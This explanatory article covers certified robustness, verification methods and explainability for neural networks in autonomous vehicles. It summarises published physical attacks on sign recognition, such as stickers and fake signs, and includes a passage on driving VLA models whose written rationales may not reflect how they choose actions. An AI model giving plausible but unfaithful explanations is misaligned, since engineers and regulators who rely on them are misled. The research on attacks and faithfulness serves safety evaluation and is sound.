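# Certified robustness and explainability for AI decision-making in autonomous vehicles

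## What a robustness certificate says about a learned driving component

Autonomous vehicles use neural networks to find other road users in data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), predict where those road users will go, and choose a path for the vehicle. Engineers train these networks by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs match recorded examples, rather than by writing rules. A trained network usually does well on inputs like those examples, but it can fail on an input that differs from a familiar one by less than a person would notice.

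Research on certified robustness looks for proofs that a given range of changes to the input cannot make the output unacceptable. Explainability research tries to identify why a system produced an output, such as which part of the image or which step of the computation made the vehicle brake. Both matter to anyone who has to argue that a vehicle is safe, because test driving covers only a sample of the situations the vehicle will meet.

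### Three designs for the driving software

A proof about a network has to start from the network's inputs and outputs, which depend on the design of the vehicle's software.

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional modular design as a chain of components that engineers develop separately: mapping, object detection, motion prediction and trajectory planning. When a pedestrian steps off the kerb, the detector receives images, typically from six to eight cameras and often together with a LiDAR point cloud. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The prediction module uses the boxes over time to predict likely paths. The planner computes a trajectory from these paths, the map and the vehicle's own speed, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and braking. An engineer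 can read what each module passes to the next. But errors are passed on too, so if the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner computes a trajectory that does not account for them.

An end-to-end network replaces the chain with a single learned function. It takes in sensor data and the vehicle's speed, and outputs a series of future positions (waypoints) or, in some designs, steering, throttle and brake values. The network learns by imitating recorded drives or by trial and error. It need not compute anything an engineer would recognise as a box around a pedestrian, which makes its mistakes hard to trace.

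A driving VLA (vision-language-action model) produces text as well as a trajectory. It combines a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, with an action head that generates the trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in images from several cameras at several moments, the vehicle's recent motion and, optionally, a navigation instruction. It generates a written rationale and then 64 waypoints a tenth of a second apart, covering a little over six seconds of driving. These models are large. The model card for a later member of the family, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), lists 32 billion weights for the vision-language part and 2.3 billion for the action head.

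Commercial systems mix the designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, LiDAR and radar data and outputs objects, a vision-language model for rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that uses both to predict other road users' behaviour and generate trajectories. A separate onboard layer then checks the trajectories. In an interview quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" refers only to how a system is trained. Error signals flow back through the whole network, which can still have parts with separate jobs.

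A component with a defined job comes with a property to prove. For a detector, the property might be that a box with the right label overlaps the pedestrian. For a network that outputs only a trajectory, someone first has to write down which trajectories are acceptable in the scene. A proof also applies only to one particular set of weights. Waymo trains large "teacher" models and distils them into smaller "student" models that run in the car, so a proof about the teacher would not apply to the student.

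### Perturbation sets and certificates

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network's output wrong. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, assumes an attacker who knows every weight in the network and may change an input x to any x′ within a fixed distance ε. A certificate's perturbation set C contains all the altered inputs it covers. C is most often an ℓp ball, which contains all inputs within distance ε of the original in the ℓp norm. With the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel value may change by at most ε, independently of the others. C can also describe sensor noise, a shifted camera or a sticker on a road sign.

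A certificate is a mathematical statement that the network's output keeps a stated property for the inputs in C, with certainty or with a stated confidence. For a network that labels an image, the calculation concerns the margin, the amount by which the score s for the right label exceeds the score for a rival label y′:

m(y′) = minimum over x′ ∈ C of [ s(x′, pedestrian) − s(x′, y′) ]

If m(y′) is above zero for every rival, no permitted change can alter the "pedestrian" classification. Suppose the margin over "background" is 4.0 on the original image, and a verifier (the program that searches for the proof) shows that it is at least 1.2 everywhere in C. Then "background" cannot outscore "pedestrian" on any image in C, including untested images and those produced by attacks not yet invented.

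### Three kinds of guarantee

Robustness certificates differ in how much they rule out. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) verify YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and distinguish three forms of certificate. Below, F is the network and φ is a yes-or-no property of its output. For a detector, φ might be that some box labelled "pedestrian" overlaps the true box with an IoU (intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover) of at least 0.5.

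The strongest form covers every input in the set:

for all x′ ∈ C: φ(F(x′)) holds

A robustness certificate rules out every counterexample in the input set C, whether it arises by chance or by design. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Approximate methods take less computation but can still require a lot of memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that even basic bound propagation, which computes a range for every value inside the network, may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO detector with 640 × 640 colour images.

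A weaker form tolerates exceptions and limits how common they are. Someone chooses a probability distribution D over C, such as uniform noise, and a tolerance α:

P( φ(F(x′)) holds ) ≥ 1 − α, for x′ drawn from D

With α = 0.001, at most one in a thousand noisy images drawn from D fails. This rules out only frequent failure under D, and the failing images can still be extremely numerous. A 640 × 640 colour image has about 1.2 million pixel values. If each may go up one brightness step, go down one or stay the same, the number of images in C is some 586,000 digits long, and a thousandth of that number is only three digits shorter. An attacker who knows the weights will search for the failing images rather than draw from D. This form is therefore useful evidence about sensor noise, provided that D resembles the noise the sensor really produces, but poor evidence about attacks.

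Computing the share 1 − α exactly requires access to the inside of the network, and Liu and colleagues find that methods of this type do not scale to large ones. The alternative is to sample, and a sample can be lucky. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") therefore adds a confidence level:

with confidence at least 1 − β: P( φ(F(x′)) holds ) ≥ 1 − α

The simplest version draws n inputs from D and checks them all. If the true share of failures were above α, the chance that all n pass would be below (1 − α)ⁿ. Keeping that bound at or below β requires n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − α), or about 6,900 samples for α = β = 0.001. The check uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any network that is practical to run several thousand times. If all n inputs pass, the PAC guarantee is that the share of failures is at most α, with confidence at least 1 − β. Rare failures remain possible,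 as they do under an exact bound on the share. Liu and colleagues accept this limitation and regard PAC methods as the most practical way to verify a full-size YOLO detector today.

A certificate with a confidence level is not always a PAC guarantee. Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and aggregates the answers. It also relies on samples, usually with a confidence of around 99.9% according to Li and colleagues, but its conclusion covers every input within a radius. The tradeoff is that the proof applies to the aggregated answer, not to the original network's single output. Because a certificate's percentage can refer to either the share of inputs covered or the confidence in the sampling, it is worth checking which is meant.

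### Verifiers, attacks and certified accuracy

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A safety argument can use an incomplete verifier. When such a verifier returns "not verified", the network may be fragile or the verifier's approximations may be too coarse, and the user just doesn't learn which. An unsound verifier is useless for a safety argument. A verifier that is sound in theory can also be unsound as implemented. Li and colleagues cite two groups who found that some complete verifiers ignore floating-point rounding errors, which an adversary can exploit to obtain a "proof" of a false property.

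Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, so researchers grade a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it handles correctly and that also carry a certificate for the chosen perturbation set. This figure depends heavily on that set. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the best certified accuracy that Li and colleagues had found by August 2022 was 68% when each pixel value could change by up to 2/255, and 40% when it could change by up to 8/255. Those results are old and the images are far simpler than street scenes, but the size of the permitted change matters for other data too, because a larger perturbation set includes more inputs that could make the network fail.

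Attacks give an upper bound on the number of images on which a network is robust, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose a network labels 80 of 100 test images correctly, the best available attack makes it mislabel 15 of those, and a sound verifier certifies 50. The network is then robust on between 50 and 65 of the images.

Adversarial training can raise the upper number. Engineers generate attacked images during training and teach the network the right answers for them, so fewer attacks succeed afterwards. This doesn't prove that the network is robust, and Li and colleagues note that sophisticated attackers can adapt to many such defences and break them again. They also note that most incomplete verifiers cannot certify much for networks trained this way, although complete verifiers have done so for small ones. To raise the certified figure of 50, engineers usually have to train the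 network with a particular verifier in mind.

"Certification" has another meaning in the car industry. When an authority certifies or approves a vehicle, it makes a legal decision about the whole product, based on many kinds of evidence. A robustness certificate is a theorem about one network and one set of inputs, and could at most be one piece of that evidence.

### An unchanged output may be an unchanged mistake

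In their general formula, φ(F(x′)) = φ(F(x)), Liu and colleagues compare the output for the altered input with the output for the original, not with the correct answer. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, a valid certificate can therefore guarantee that it will miss the pedestrian in every altered image as well. On test data, researchers can fix this by also checking the output against the correct answer. Certified accuracy includes this check, and Liu and colleagues include it for their detector when they require overlap with the true box. The correct answer isn't available on the road, so a vehicle that computed certificates while driving could establish that its current output is stable, but not that it is correct.

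More robustness isn't always better. A planner that output the same straight path for every input would satisfy the unchanged-output formula for any perturbation set, but some changes to the scene should change the output. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that changes lanes to avoid a fallen tree, but should carry straight on once the tree is gone. Whoever defines a perturbation set is therefore judging that the same driving action is right throughout the set.

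### Plausible and faithful explanations

A robustness certificate does not explain the output it protects. Engineers look for reasons in explanations, such as a heat map over the image or, with a driving vision-language-action (VLA) model, a sentence. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) opens with a model that writes that it will slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk, and then outputs a trajectory. If the car does brake, a passenger who can see the pedestrian will find the sentence convincing.

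However, different computations could produce the same sentence and the same braking. The image of the pedestrian may have caused the braking. Or the network may slow at every painted crosswalk, and the text generator, trained on human commentary, may have produced the reason a person would have given.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The sentence about the pedestrian is plausible whether or not the pedestrian caused the braking, but it is faithful only if the pedestrian did. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The braking car is a good reason to agree, because an engineer who believes the sentence will expect the car to brake for someone crossing where the road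 has no markings, and it will not if the network responds to painted crosswalks instead of pedestrians.

The design of driving vision-language-action models (VLAs) allows a mismatch between the reasoning a model writes and how it selects its action. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner or action head produced the action. Better driving doesn't rule out this mismatch because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, generating the text may improve a model's performance without reflecting how the model selects its action.

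One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to use counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the input or of the model's own text. An experimenter can erase the pedestrian from the camera images and see whether the car still slows, or rewrite the text while keeping the images unchanged and see whether the trajectory changes. Manalu and colleagues did both and found that the link between text and trajectory was often weak. These tests are indirect because no one can simply determine the model's true reason from its weights. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes the available measures of faithfulness as proxies that rest on different assumptions, so whether an explanation is judged faithful can depend on the test as well as the model.

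## How sensor noise and attacks are turned into sets of allowed inputs

A robustness certificate covers only the inputs in its perturbation set. To build that set, engineers must express physical disturbances, such as a loose camera mount, a dirty lens or a sticker on a stop sign, in numbers that a verifier can use. They take a recorded input x, define how the disturbance changes it, and limit the size of the change. If the definition or the limit is wrong, even a valid proof can have little relevance to real driving conditions.

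### Balls around an image

A camera typically stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A limit of ε = 8/255 therefore lets every value move up or down by eight brightness steps, about 3% of the full range:

C = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i }

This ℓ∞ ball contains images with slight changes in exposure, mild compression artefacts or the faint patterns that an attacker with access to the digital image might add. It doesn't contain an image with one dead pixel, because that pixel may be off by 200 steps.

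An ℓ2 ball limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so it allows a large change to a few pixel values or a tiny change to many. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, compare networks at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. An attacker within that radius could change one value by 36 steps on the 0–255 scale, or all 1.2 million values of a 640 × 640 colour image by 0.03 of a step each. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the general rule that, for an image with d pixel values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius r guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only r/√d. On a large image, such a certificate can therefore fail to cover a change in overall brightness that is too small to see.

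Even a small shift of the image usually falls outside both balls. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that a one-pixel shift looks subtle to a person but is usually large in any ℓp norm. If the green value jumps from 40 to 220 at the edge of a white letter on a red sign, a one-pixel shift changes values along that edge by 180, more than twenty times the limit of eight.

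### Random noise and a worst-case opponent

The natural way to describe sensor noise is with a probability distribution, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ for the noise added to every pixel value. This suits a camera's electronic noise in low light, provided σ has been measured at the relevant temperature and exposure. It does not cover attacks or structured faults, such as a smear across the lens.

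Testing with random noise can miss failures that an attacker could cause with much smaller changes. Suppose a linear detector's margin of "stop sign" over "background" is a weighted sum of 1,228,800 pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.00001 per brightness step, and that the margin is currently 4.0. If noise moves every value eight steps up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel out. The standard deviation of the change in the margin is 8 × 0.00001 × √1,228,800, or about 0.09, so random testing would almost never produce a failure. An attacker who knows the weights can move every value one step in the harmful direction, so that all the effects add up and the margin falls by 12.3, about three times the drop needed to erase it. Real networks are not linear, but attackers use gradient descent to find a harmful direction in them too.

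A guarantee against an attacker doesn't necessarily cover sensor noise. It covers any noise that stays inside the set, but Gaussian noise has no upper limit. Even when σ is only two steps, dozens of the image's 1.2 million values will typically change by more than eight steps, which puts the image outside the ℓ∞ ball. The network will probably still handle the image correctly, but the certificate doesn't prove that it will.

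### Angles, patches and LiDAR points

If the disturbance has a physical parameter, the set can be a range of that parameter. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, do this for camera movement. Their parameter κ can hold changes in the camera's roll, pitch, yaw and position, and the set contains every image that results from some κ in a chosen range B:

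C = { image of the scene after movement κ : κ ∈ B }

If yaw varies between 0° and 10°, for example, the set is a curve through the space of images. A single pixel may go from black to white to grey along this curve as the edge of a sign passes over it. The set covers a camera pointing slightly the wrong way or a sign at a slightly different angle. The formula assumes that the object is flat, that the lens distortion is known and that nothing blocks the view of it as the viewpoint changes, so it suits signs and road markings better than pedestrians (geometric certificates have their own section).

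The usual set for a sticker is a bounded patch, meaning the attacker may place one rectangle anywhere in the image and give the pixels inside it any values. A 32 × 32 patch covers 0.25% of a 640 × 640 image but has about 371,000 possible positions, and a patch defence has to handle them all. The set includes any sticker, graffiti or mud that fits inside the rectangle, but not disturbances that spread beyond it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks on sign recognition that use projected light, lasers, shadows and a sticker on the camera itself. Distance also matters, because a sticker covers four times as many pixels when the car is half as far away.

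A LiDAR scan is a list of points in space, so its perturbation set can limit how many points change. A typical set allows up to *a* points to be added, up to *b* to be deleted, and up to *m* to move by at most a fixed number of centimetres each. This can describe stray returns from raindrops, lost returns from a dark surface, or an attacker who fires a laser at the sensor to create false points. A misaligned sensor moves every point, so it exceeds any small *m* even if each point moves very little. A rotation range would describe that fault better.

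### What rain, fog and glare do to detectors

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 30 mph and ran five off-the-shelf detectors on its camera images (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). They required the detectors' average confidence in the sign to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m, roughly its stopping distance on a dry road.

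In clear weather with the sign in full view, the detectors passed easily. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings, but obstructions caused some of the worst results. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather, average confidence was close to zero at 25.55 m and reached 0.75 only within 13.55 m. When the researchers altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture, average confidence was about 0.40 in clear weather and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. Confidence could also fall as the car got closer. On one rainy night, it dropped from 0.68 at 16.55 m to 0.55 at 13.55 m.

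The rain results are lenient, if anything, because the team used the dry-road stopping distance throughout. By their own formula, a wet road roughly doubles it, to about 51 m. But the simulator's weather is crude, and the detectors weren't trained specifically for driving. The team also made two runs with a real car and a person partly blocking the sign. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign at the stopping distance. At 10 mph, they found it early, but their average confidence dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m before recovering. Two runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that the unstable behaviour also occurs outside the simulator.

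Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, used real cameras and artificial rain on a test track in Virginia. They multiplied each detection's confidence by its IoU with the true box, and looked for the greatest distance at which this score exceeds a threshold with at least a chosen probability. Averaged over many thresholds and probabilities, the distances for a parked red car were:

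| Detector | Clear daylight | Rainy daylight | Rainy night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 m | 57.2 m | 3.8 m |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 m | 86.6 m | 29.6 m |
| GLIP | 60.2 m | 42.6 m | 37.3 m |

The best of the three in clear daylight was the worst on a rainy night, so performance in good weather is a poor guide to performance in other conditions. The data include no dry night, so nobody can tell how much of the last column is due to darkness. The rain rate, which one would need to define a perturbation set that ends at a stated rate, is also unclear. Jiang and colleagues give it as 64 mm per hour in the main text, but as 20 and 40 mm per hour in the supplement.

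Neither study measured how much the weather changed the pixel values, but a textbook model of fog can give an estimate. Fog turns a pixel value I into tI + (1 − t)A, where A is the brightness of the fog and t = e^(−βz) is the share of light that gets through over a distance z. With visibility of about 100 m, β is roughly 0.03 per metre, and t is about 0.46 for a sign 25.55 m away. If A is 200, the green value of the red paint rises from 40 to 126 and that of the white letters falls from 220 to 209, but a person could still read the sign.

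An ℓ∞ ball needs an ε of at least 86/255 to contain this foggy image. A ball of that size also contains an image in which the paint is at 126 and the letters are at 134, which makes the word "STOP" nearly invisible. No network could read the sign in every image in that ball, so no verifier could prove that one does. Durand and colleagues make the same objection to using large balls for viewpoint changes. They place noise and small brightness changes inside the ball, new viewpoints outside it, and lens flare and snow even further out.

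A range for β avoids the problem for fog if the fog model is right and the distance to every surface in the image is known. Rain is harder to model because streaks, spray and drops on the lens need many parameters. Strong glare pushes pixel values to their maximum and destroys the information in them, so the correct response may be to slow down rather than keep the same output.

### Attacks on real cars

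*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how general such attacks are. They reproduced three published methods that use stickers to make a sign undetectable and tried them on four recent car models, without inside knowledge of the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of three runs, and the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

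The low figure doesn't mean that the cars' networks are robust. After seeing a sign for a second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute until they had driven past. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an attack that creates a false sign has to work only once. If an attack works half the time at each of four independent moments, it hides a sign in 6% of approaches but creates a false one in 94%.

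*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also fits this pattern. Its fake signs made two commercial systems display a speed limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of runs. Both studies tested driver-assistance functions in sunny weather, so neither number applies to a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor.

The memory also changes which certificates would help. Certifying the detection in one frame of the approach could be enough against a hiding attack, but defending against a fake sign requires certifying that the network reports no sign in any frame. An ℓp ball around a picture of an empty roadside wouldn't help, because a picture with a fake sign is far outside it.

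### Are ℓp certificates worth having?

Gilmer and colleagues made the best-known case against the small-perturbation model in 2018. They looked for real systems where attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a car to run a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also go missing without an attacker, so the vehicle has to handle missing signs anyway. They doubted that making a classifier more robust to invisible changes would be an improvement if it became worse at recognizing ordinary signs.

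Mangal and colleagues defend the ℓp model as a minimum requirement, while accepting that it is both too weak, since real attackers aren't bound by it, and too strong, since it gives the attacker control over every pixel. A network that changes its answer because of a meaningless pattern is relying on something a person would consider irrelevant, whether or not anyone attacks it. They also argue that the ℓp ball is hard to replace, because nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", and if a second network judges similarity, an attacker can fool both networks at once.

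They also prove that certified accuracy on undisturbed data is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack within ε, so long as inputs with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. (In practice a finite test set only estimates it.)

Cullen and colleagues replied in 2025 that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Their main point concerns a deployed system, which doesn't know the correct answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that an input with a certificate is not an adversarial example, while Cullen and colleagues prove that a certificate can't be used to tell whether somebody has attacked the input. The two theorems are compatible because the first assumes that the attacker stayed within ε. In that case, as Cullen and colleagues agree, the network gives the same answer as it would have on the original input. If the attacker went further, the altered input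 can have a valid certificate for the wrong answer. An attacker who can see the certificates can even use them to guide the search for such an input.

Cullen and colleagues agree in principle with the objection that some protection is better than none, but they expect people who hear the word "guarantee" to neglect other defences. They offer no measurements to support this prediction.

The dispute is mostly about whether real attackers stay inside the ℓp ball. For road signs, the field evidence favours the critics, because stickers, posters and bags aren't small in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. An ℓp certificate for a driving camera is therefore weak evidence of robustness on the road. The strongest remaining argument for ℓp research is that researchers can reuse its methods for other sets of inputs. Mangal and colleagues give the example of rotations, where researchers put the ball around the angle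 instead of the pixels. Durand and colleagues similarly turn a range of camera movements into bounds on each pixel value, and pass these to a verifier built for neural networks.

### Writing an operational design domain as a list of sets

An operational design domain is a manufacturer's description of the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. Durand and colleagues argue that verification should handle the full range of disturbances within it. One could try to write it as a list of perturbation sets, to apply to each recorded scene in a test collection. For a slow urban shuttle, part of the list might look like this (the limits are invented):

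| Condition | Perturbation set | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise from −10 °C to 40 °C | Noise distribution | Recordings of a still scene at those temperatures |
| Camera within 1° of its intended angle | Range of roll, pitch and yaw | A geometric model of the scene |
| Fog with visibility above 200 m | Range of β | The distance to every visible surface |
| A sticker covering up to 2% of a sign | Any change inside one small rectangle | A reason to expect nothing larger |
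| Up to 50 stray or missing LiDAR points | Bounded additions and deletions | Counts from drives in drizzle |
| Rain up to 10 mm per hour | No agreed formula | Recorded or simulated rain, and statistics |

The noise and rain rows would give guarantees about how often the network fails, while the other rows could in principle give guarantees about every input in the set.

Conditions also occur together. A certificate for fog and another for a tilted camera don't cover a tilted camera in fog, which needs a set with both parameters. Vassilev and colleagues tested every combination of five weather settings, at three levels each, with four degrees of obstruction, which made 972 scenarios. Ten levels per weather setting would have made 400,000. A proof over continuous ranges doesn't have to check each combination separately, but every added parameter still enlarges the set and makes the proof harder.

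No such list is complete. Each set surrounds a recorded scene, so a junction unlike any in the collection has no certificate. The list also leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of and attacks on the training process, such as a hidden trigger planted in the training data. Gilmer and colleagues mention pedestrians who wear shirts with road signs printed on them, and intersections where the stop sign is missing. In the second case the detector has nothing to find, so the rest of the vehicle has to keep the approach safe.

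## Proving robustness by bounding every layer of the network

A perturbation set usually contains too many inputs to test one by one, so a verifier computes bounds for the whole set at once. It starts with a range for each input value, then computes ranges layer by layer until it reaches the output. The computed output range always contains the true one, but approximations can make it wider. If the whole computed range is on the safe side of the limit, the property holds for every input in the set. If only part of it is, the result is inconclusive, because the unsafe part may come from the approximations. Most research on these verifiers aims to remove this extra width.

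### Interval bound propagation

Take a tiny network with two inputs and two ReLU units:

y = relu(x1 − x2) − relu(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.15

Suppose the recorded input is x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 0.4, and each value may be off by up to 0.1. The perturbation set is an ℓ∞ ball in which x1 runs from 0.5 to 0.7 and x2 from 0.3 to 0.5. The task is to prove that the margin, y, stays above zero for every input in this set.

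Interval bound propagation handles each operation separately:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. It is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The second ReLU turns this into a range from 0 to 0.2.
- y is therefore at least 0 − 0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05.

This bound is valid, but it can't prove robustness because it doesn't rule out a negative margin. It is also too loose. The first ReLU outputs 0 only when x1 is 0.5, and the second outputs 0.2 only when x1 is 0.7. No single input produces both outputs, but the intervals don't record that the two units share an input.

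The method needs only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, because it stores two numbers for each value. Its weakness is that the excess width of the ranges compounds from layer to layer. If every layer made the ranges 1.5 times wider than necessary, the output range of a 20-layer network would be more than 3,000 times too wide.

### Replacing a ReLU with straight lines

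A method called CROWN keeps track of the shared inputs by bounding each value with a linear expression instead of a pair of numbers. The first ReLU in the example needs no approximation, because it simply outputs x1 − x2. The second is "unstable", meaning that its input z = x1 + x2 − 1 can have either sign. CROWN encloses its bent curve between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the curve at z = −0.2 and z = 0.2:

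relu(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.1

The lower line can be αz for any slope α from 0 to 1. Because y subtracts the second ReLU, a lower bound on y needs only the upper line:

y ≥ (x1 − x2) − [0.5(x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.1] + 0.15 = 0.5x1 − 1.5x2 + 0.55

The smallest value of this expression in the set is 0.05, at x1 = x2 = 0.5, which proves that y is positive. This bound is better than −0.05 because the x1 terms partly cancel once they are in the same expression.

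In a deep network, CROWN starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the ReLUs of the last layer with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. To draw the lines, it needs a range for every unstable ReLU, so it first does a similar calculation for each earlier layer. α-CROWN refines this by tuning the slopes α with gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so poor tuning only weakens the result.

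### Branch and bound

Now suppose the requirement is stricter, and y has to stay above 0.1. The linear bound of 0.05 is too low. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem according to the sign of z:

- If z ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so y = x1 − x2 + 0.15, which is at least 0.15.
- If z ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs z, so y = (x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) + 0.15 = 1.15 − 2x2, which is also at least 0.15.

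Every input belongs to one of the two branches, so y is at least 0.15 throughout the set. This bound is exact because y equals 0.15 at x1 = x2 = 0.5. Splitting would not have helped without the linear expressions. In the second branch, plain intervals still allow the first ReLU to output 0 while the second outputs 0.2, which gives −0.05 again.

For a larger network, the verifier keeps a list of open branches. It computes a bound for each one and closes the branches where the bound is high enough to prove the property. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and reports a counterexample. Otherwise it picks another unstable ReLU in an open branch and splits again. Once a branch has fixed the sign of every ReLU, the network is linear there and the verifier can find the exact minimum, which makes the method complete.

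The condition that defines a branch can also tighten the bound. The original box of inputs usually contains points that violate the condition z ≤ 0, and these could lower the minimum. β-CROWN penalizes these points with an adjustable weight β. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this penalty with the tuned slopes and runs many branches in parallel on a graphics processor.

A network with n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ branches, or about a trillion for n = 40. Good bounds usually let the verifier eliminate most of them early. Liu and colleagues credit a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues with proving that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, though the proof doesn't rule one out.

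### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The best measure of current tools is an annual contest, whose latest results appear in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for a timeout and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The tools run on rented machines of equal cost. On each benchmark (a set of related tasks), the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100.

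The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. The leading tools were:

| Tool | Score | Tasks solved, out of 3,373 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN had also come first the year before, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with an AI coding agent, Claude Code. Another newcomer, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without any splitting. It proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which gives a rough idea of how much splitting and better engineering add.

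One benchmark shows that an NP-complete problem can still be easy in practice. It contains 100 random puzzles from 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete logic problem, rewritten as ReLU networks. The puzzles have up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all of them, and α,β-CROWN typically took less than a second for each.

Six benchmarks are somewhat relevant to driving. The counts below are for α,β-CROWN, and "unresolved" means it timed out or gave no valid answer for another reason.

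| Benchmark | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign classifiers, images up to 64 × 64 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Simplified YOLO detector, 52 × 52 images | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Generated images of a car ahead | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Sign detector with two free inputs | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 | 16 | 0 |

The traffic-sign results show a weakness in the networks rather than the verifiers. The three networks have 0.9 to 1.8 million weights and classify between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark uses three images per network and five values of ε from 1 to 15, presumably in brightness steps on the 0–255 scale. α,β-CROWN found an image within the limit that violates the property in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any. Judging by the order of the results, eight of the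 nine unresolved cases have ε = 1, where eight minutes were not enough to find a proof or an attack.

These networks are also awkward to verify. They are "binarised", meaning most of their weights are +1 or −1 and a step function replaces the ReLU. If the input to a step can be slightly above or below zero, its output can be either extreme, so the linear bounds become very loose.

The YOLO result looks much better, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for most of the proofs. However, the team that proposed the benchmark replaced the main part of the detector with a much smaller network and used adversarial training. The property is also weaker than a driver would want. It requires only one of the 845 candidate boxes to report the right object with enough confidence. It also leaves out non-maximum suppression, the later step in which a detector discards overlapping boxes. That step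 can discard a well-placed box in favour of a badly placed one with a higher score.

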